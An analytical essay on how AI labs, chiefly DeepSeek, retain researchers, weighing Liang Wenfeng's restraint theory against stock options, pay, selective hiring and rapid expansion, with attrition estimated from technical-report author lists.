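OpenAI gave its entire staff a week off in the summer of 2025, while Meta was recruiting its researchers. Gizmodo calls this a strategic retreat in the contest for talent rather than a wellness measure, though it could have been both. For someone who works 80 hours a week, a week off lowers the average over a year by only about an hour and a half a week. OpenAI has not published evidence that the break kept anyone from leaving.

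Regular time off may do more. *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) describes trials at Boston Consulting Group in which every member of a team had to take a set day or evening off each week. Afterwards, they were happier with their jobs than colleagues on other teams and more likely to see a long-term future at the firm. The teams had to plan together to cover for one another, which may have helped as much as the time off. The finding about staying also rests on what people said they intended, which is easier to change than whether they actually resign.

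### Do long hours cause people to leave?

Even if the labs with the longest hours lost the most people, long hours might not be the cause. For example, people at a lab might work 50 hours a week in a calm year, when 10% of them leave, and 75 hours in a year of fierce competition, when 20% leave. If more people left only because rivals were making twice as many offers, cutting the hours back to 50 would not have kept anyone.

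Departures can also cause long hours. If ten people share 500 hours of work a week and two leave, the remaining eight have to work 62.5 hours each until replacements arrive. If the extra work drives out a third person, the other seven have to work more than 71. An outsider who saw only an overworked team with high turnover could not tell whether the long hours or the departures came first.

It is hard to tell whether long hours drive researchers away, because the most ambitious may work the longest hours and also attract the most offers. Thinking Machines had lost 13 of its 42 founding members by May 2026, according to The Next Web, but Meta and OpenAI were offering them huge sums at the time. High pay can also hide the harm from long hours, if exhausted people stay until their shares vest and then resign.

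The little evidence that compares labs doesn't show that hours explain their differences in retention. Staff described weeks of more than 90 hours at both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet by SignalFire's count Anthropic kept a clearly larger share of its recruits. The comparison is rough because the hours and retention figures cover different people and periods. A lab could learn much more by giving randomly chosen teams a protected day off each week and comparing their resignations with those of other teams over the next year or two.

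## Does restraint keep DeepSeek's team stable?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks he can keep his researchers by asking less of them. He calls this restraint, and it means giving up products, users and profit to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But at least five well-known researchers left while he ran the company this way. News of departures became rare only after DeepSeek raised outside money in 2026 and gave its staff valuable stock options.

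### Liang's theory

At the investors' meeting whose transcript later leaked, Liang said that DeepSeek turns down side projects such as video generation, so its researchers have less to do. The company can then leave about half of their time unassigned, set no performance targets and avoid overtime. He thinks people who can follow their own ideas stay curious and committed, which keeps the team together. He also thinks that if the earliest employees stay, the rest will.

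DeepSeek's founder said of his researchers that "no one manages them", according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime*. He was speaking to investors, who couldn't easily check the claim. The article wrongly reports that he was speaking to his staff, who would have known whether it was true.

*DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article on a Chinese venture capital news site, reports that Liang thinks people can rarely do good work for more than six to eight hours a day. Part of his case against overtime is that tired researchers make bad decisions, which waste expensive chips. Studies of fatigue give this argument some support, at least in labs where chips limit the number of experiments.

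DeepSeek has lost customers because of its restraint. *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (杨, 2026), an article in China News Weekly, reports that DeepSeek had more than 20 million daily users a week after it released R1 in January 2025. Liang made little effort to keep them or earn money from them. He told investors that the prizes in front of them might be small compared with those further on. He sets prices just high enough to recover the cost of new hardware in about ten months. Liang said that when DeepSeek cut a planned price, many employees cheered in the company's group chat because they wanted more people to use their work.

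Free time on this scale leaves a lab with far fewer hours for planned projects. Suppose 300 researchers work 40 hours a week on six equal projects, so each project gets 2,000 hours a week. If the lab leaves half of everyone's time unassigned, it has enough hours for only three projects at that pace. It must drop the other three, hire 300 more people or let all six slow down. The free hours may still produce something useful, and Liang is betting that they produce the best ideas.

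### An early intern's account

The fullest account from inside DeepSeek comes from a former intern to whom 杨 gives the pseudonym Chi Yu. He joined in July 2023, in the first year of his doctorate, and stayed for a year. Nobody at the company had worked on reinforcement learning, his speciality, and Liang asked Chi to teach him about it. Chi built the first version of the software DeepSeek used to train language models with reinforcement learning. Once the software had proved effective, Liang assigned more researchers to help him.

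Chi remembers that Liang kept asking about technical details at weekly meetings but let people try their own approach first. Colleagues filled in wherever someone was needed. The staff was so small that each person could use a great deal of computing power. Chi later interned at Meta, where he found more emphasis on individual heroes.

His account supports what Liang says about autonomy, but he left before rivals began bidding heavily for DeepSeek's staff. Much of what he liked came from the company being small. He also said DeepSeek paid better than many of its competitors, so even in its first year the company did not rely on autonomy alone.

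Researchers' freedom also has limits. Most of the core researchers who were labelling data probably wouldn't have chosen that work.

### Who left

钛媒体's *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* counts at least five core researchers confirmed to have left DeepSeek between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The table lists the date each person joined their new employer, and some may have left DeepSeek earlier.

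| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | Next employer | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Early member who worked on V3 | Xiaomi, as head of its MiMo models | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Core author of the first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan team | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Head of multimodal research | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, as chief scientist | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | Core contributor to V3 and R1 | ByteDance's Seed lab, as one of the heads of its agent work | April 2026 |
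| Wei Haoran | Software that reads text in images | Not reported | Not reported |

Money probably attracted some of them. Xiaomi reportedly offered Luo around 10 million yuan a year ($1.5 million). DeepSeek's job adverts in February 2025 listed top pay of about 1 million yuan for core research posts. ByteDance's programme for outstanding graduates paid about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 and between 3 and 5 million in 2025, according to 钛媒体. DeepSeek's pay had been generous in 2023, but other companies' offers had since risen far above it.

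DeepSeek's flat structure may also have led some people to leave. 冯 writes that the research team has roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else. Luo, Ruan and Guo all took leading positions elsewhere, and DeepSeek would have found it hard to offer them such positions without adding the layers of management that Liang avoids.

Restraint can also leave some specialists with less to do. Ruan and Wei worked on images, while DeepSeek had put most of its effort into text. But Guo worked on reasoning and code, which were central to the company's plans, so a narrow research programme can't explain every departure.

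Few of the people who left DeepSeek have started companies, in a year when many researchers left other Chinese labs to do so. According to 冯, most moved to large companies or returned to universities. 冯 suggests that because DeepSeek has so few managers, it produces few people whom investors see as ready-made founders. This may be why DeepSeek has not had a group exit like the one at Google DeepMind, where Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop.

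Liang's claim about the earliest staff covers only what happens if they stay, so the departures don't refute it. But Luo and Wang were both early members, and there was no mass departure after they left. The others' loyalty may depend less on the earliest staff than Liang thinks.

### What the author lists show

DeepSeek marks departed colleagues in its technical reports, which few labs do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the model it released in April, lists about 270 researchers and engineers, with an asterisk beside the ten (3.7%) who had left. Those ten include Wang, Ruan, Guo and Wei, but the report doesn't list Luo.

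The asterisks mark people who worked on V4 and left at any time before the report. That period could be longer or shorter than a year, so the 3.7% isn't an annual attrition rate. The list omits anyone who left before contributing to V4, and its total includes recent recruits who have barely had time to leave. Some of the ten may also have been interns whose placements ended.

A growing lab's report can therefore have few asterisks even if the lab has lost many people. Suppose a lab starts the year with 150 researchers and hires 128 more. Of the original 150, 20 leave, 12 of them after working on the new model. The report lists the 258 researchers who remain and those 12 leavers, so asterisks mark 4.4% of the 270 names, although the lab has lost 13% of its original staff.

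Tracking the same people from one author list to the next gives a better estimate. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of V4, reproduces the author list of the December 2024 V3 report in its references. Of the first 98 people whose names appear there in full, 72 are listed in the V4 report without an asterisk, five are listed with one, and 21 are missing.

The next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), came out in September. It puts asterisks beside seven researchers and engineers whom the V4 report had listed as current staff. About eight others are no longer listed at all.

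Missing names are weak evidence of departure. Two of the 21 people missing from the V4 report return in the V4.1-Flash report, V3's authors included data labellers whom DeepSeek may later have stopped crediting, and some people may have changed how they write their names. If a share *R* of the group remains after *m* months, yearly attrition is

a = 1 − R^(12/m)

The lower rates in the table count only people marked with an asterisk. The higher rates also count those who disappeared without one, except the two who returned.

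| Period | People followed | Marked as departed | Missing | Implied yearly attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to V4, about 16 months | 98 | 5 | 19 | 4% to 19% |
| V4 to V4.1-Flash, about 5 months | 260 | 7 | About 8 | 6% to 13% |

DeepSeek's attrition is therefore probably within the usual range for a frontier lab. SignalFire's retention figures imply about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The first row includes some business staff and labellers, so the two rows cover slightly different kinds of people. The second row would rise to between 10% and 21% if DeepSeek had updated the V4 author list in June, because the same departures would then have happened over about three months.

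Neither row shows that departures fell sharply after the funding. Journalists reported almost none after April, but DeepSeek marked seven more people as departed by September. Some of the seven may have left in April or May, before the first round closed. Even so, journalists reported so few departures partly because they follow only well-known employees.

### Options and other explanations

The relaxed working conditions had been in place since 2023, including when Luo and Guo left, so they can't explain why reports of departures became rarer in 2026. Restraint may still have kept departures lower throughout.

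Stock options are an obvious possible reason for the team's stability. 杨 explains that while DeepSeek had no outside investors and no plans to list, its staff could not tell what their options were worth. The first funding round put a price on the company's shares. According to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. An English text published by the business site 36Kr overstates the funding tenfold. A second round later raised more than 100 billion yuan at a valuation of over 500 billion.

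Even a small share of such a company is worth a lot to a staff of several hundred. If 600 employees held options on 2% of it, each employee's options would be worth an average of about 17 million yuan ($2.5 million), before the cost of exercising them. 冯 reports that important and long-serving employees received many options, worth a considerable sum. Nobody has published the vesting terms, so it isn't clear how much someone would lose by leaving now.

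Liang himself credits stock options with helping to keep the team stable. He told investors that team stability was DeepSeek's greatest risk, and that he would certainly achieve AGI if he could keep the team together. He said the first funding round had eased this risk because his staff now held a fair number of options worth a lot of money. An AI entrepreneur told 杨 that DeepSeek probably didn't need so much outside money just to train models, since Liang's hedge fund could pay for that. If so, Liang may have sold part of the company largely to give his staff's options a value.

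But several other things changed at about the same time. Investors reportedly agreed not to recruit DeepSeek's staff. The second round gave many more firms a reason to protect the company. And the people most willing to accept an outside offer may have already left. With only one company and a few months of data, nobody can separate the effect of the options from the effects of these other changes.

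Selective hiring is another possible reason people stay. *梁文锋不需要天才* (闫, 2026), an article in the magazine China Entrepreneur, draws on interviews with candidates DeepSeek turned down in 2026. One knew at least five technical people from large companies who had been interviewed without getting an offer. Another said DeepSeek had told him there was nothing wrong with him, but that it wanted the best. An AI entrepreneur thought DeepSeek kept its standards high partly to screen out people who wanted its name on their CV before founding a company. Xiao Mafeng, who runs the recruitment firm TTC, said DeepSeek promises nobody a management post.

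If such screening works, DeepSeek employs people who would be unlikely to leave whatever their hours or targets. Suppose 20% of applicants would leave within a year and the other 80% almost never would. If interviews reject half of the first group and none of the second, about 11% of recruits will leave within a year, even though the job is no more attractive.

Prestige can help a lab keep its researchers or make them targets for rivals. Xiao told 闫 that no company since the rise of ByteDance had had so many people trying to get in. A researcher who leaves DeepSeek gives up a place that many others want. But after R1's success, rivals also knew whom to recruit, and they soon began hiring DeepSeek's staff.

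The strongest evidence for restraint comes from Google DeepMind, where some researchers reportedly left because the lab had moved from research to products. DeepSeek's departures fit this explanation less well, because Luo, Wang and Guo left a research-focused company for Xiaomi, Tencent and ByteDance, which make most of their money from products.

### What expansion puts at stake

AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 DeepSeek announced plans to at least double the staff of every department. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) lists 33 kinds of job, including building data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

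The company was already growing fast by September. The V4.1-Flash report lists about 465 researchers and engineers, up from 270 for V4, and about 126 business and compliance staff, up from 48. Some of the added people may have worked there earlier without being credited, but most are probably new.

Growth on this scale dilutes a team even if nobody leaves. Nearly half of the researchers and engineers on the September list were not on the V4 list. The chance that two people picked at random from the September list both worked on V4 is only about 28%. Liang attributes DeepSeek's success to a shared understanding that nobody has written down, and newcomers can learn it only from colleagues, many of whom are also new.

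His time is also limited. Spending just ten minutes a week with each of 465 researchers and engineers would take him more than 77 hours, longer than a 996 week. He will have to appoint managers or know much less about what people are doing. 钛媒体 also points out that when a lab depends on its founder to direct the research, nobody may be able to correct him if he chooses the wrong technical direction.

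DeepSeek is also taking on the kind of work that Liang said it avoided. Its Harness team builds the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Chang (2026), in *DeepSeek’s Harness team rushes to join the global AI agent race*, describes its recruits' job as turning models into commercial tools. In September the team's head, Cui Tianyi, advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years of experience. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, noted that none of the posts was in research. In October DeepSeek combined the team with the teams behind its website, app and developer platform to form a product division.

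DeepSeek could hire more researchers without reducing their free time, since doubling the team on the same projects would leave each person with less assigned work. But products bring customers who expect repairs at night and new features on schedule. An engineer can't leave half the week unassigned while a service used by millions keeps failing, and 钛媒体 describes DeepSeek's servers as frequently down.

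The company has also changed whom it hires. Liang used to prefer recent graduates because he thought experienced people tell you how something should be done, while beginners try many approaches. DeepSeek now seeks experienced people for its new engineering posts, and a recruiter told 钛媒体 that it often wants people with deep knowledge of one narrow field. People who have spent ten years at a large company may bring its habits with them, such as setting targets and working late.

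DeepSeek has kept some of its restraint. V4.1-Flash accepts images but produces only text, so DeepSeek has not followed its rivals into generating video. Liang also has more protection from investors than most founders. His investors have no votes and must hold their shares for five years, so they can't easily force him to chase profits.

A stock market listing could weaken that protection. 冯 reports that DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, possibly by 2027, and that in September it hired a chief financial officer from the investment firm Hillhouse. The STAR Market allows shares with extra votes, so Liang could keep control. But a listing would let employees sell their shares, so their options would give them less reason to stay.

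The new product division could be a better test of Liang's theory than anything so far. Its staff have options in the same company as the researchers, but will probably have more deadlines and less free time. If they leave much faster than researchers with similar pay, seniority and outside offers, restraint probably matters. If both groups leave only once their options vest, money was probably the main reason they stayed.

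### Could other labs copy it?

Few labs could afford to give up as much revenue as DeepSeek has. Liang's hedge fund spent about 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters before ChatGPT appeared, and it kept paying for research while DeepSeek earned little. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors and product revenue, so they can't stop serving customers to give researchers more free time.

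A start-up with patient investors can copy DeepSeek's narrow focus, but that may not be enough to keep its team. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would have one goal and one product, and that product schedules would not distract its staff. A year later, its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. This is only one departure, but it shows that a rich rival can hire people from a lab with even fewer products than DeepSeek.

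Large labs could more easily copy DeepSeek's working practices within a single research group. They could drop individual targets, leave part of the week free and have other teams deal with customers. The group would still need enough computing power to let people test their own ideas. Chi Yu had plenty when DeepSeek was small, but at a lab where experiments already wait for chips, free time may just make the wait longer.

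Removing targets is also riskier for a lab that can't choose its staff as carefully. DeepSeek puts some candidates through more than six interviews, questions them closely about their papers and still has more applicants than it wants. A less famous lab would probably have to hire some people who need closer supervision. Managers there might take months to notice that someone was doing very little, because even good research can take a long time to produce results.
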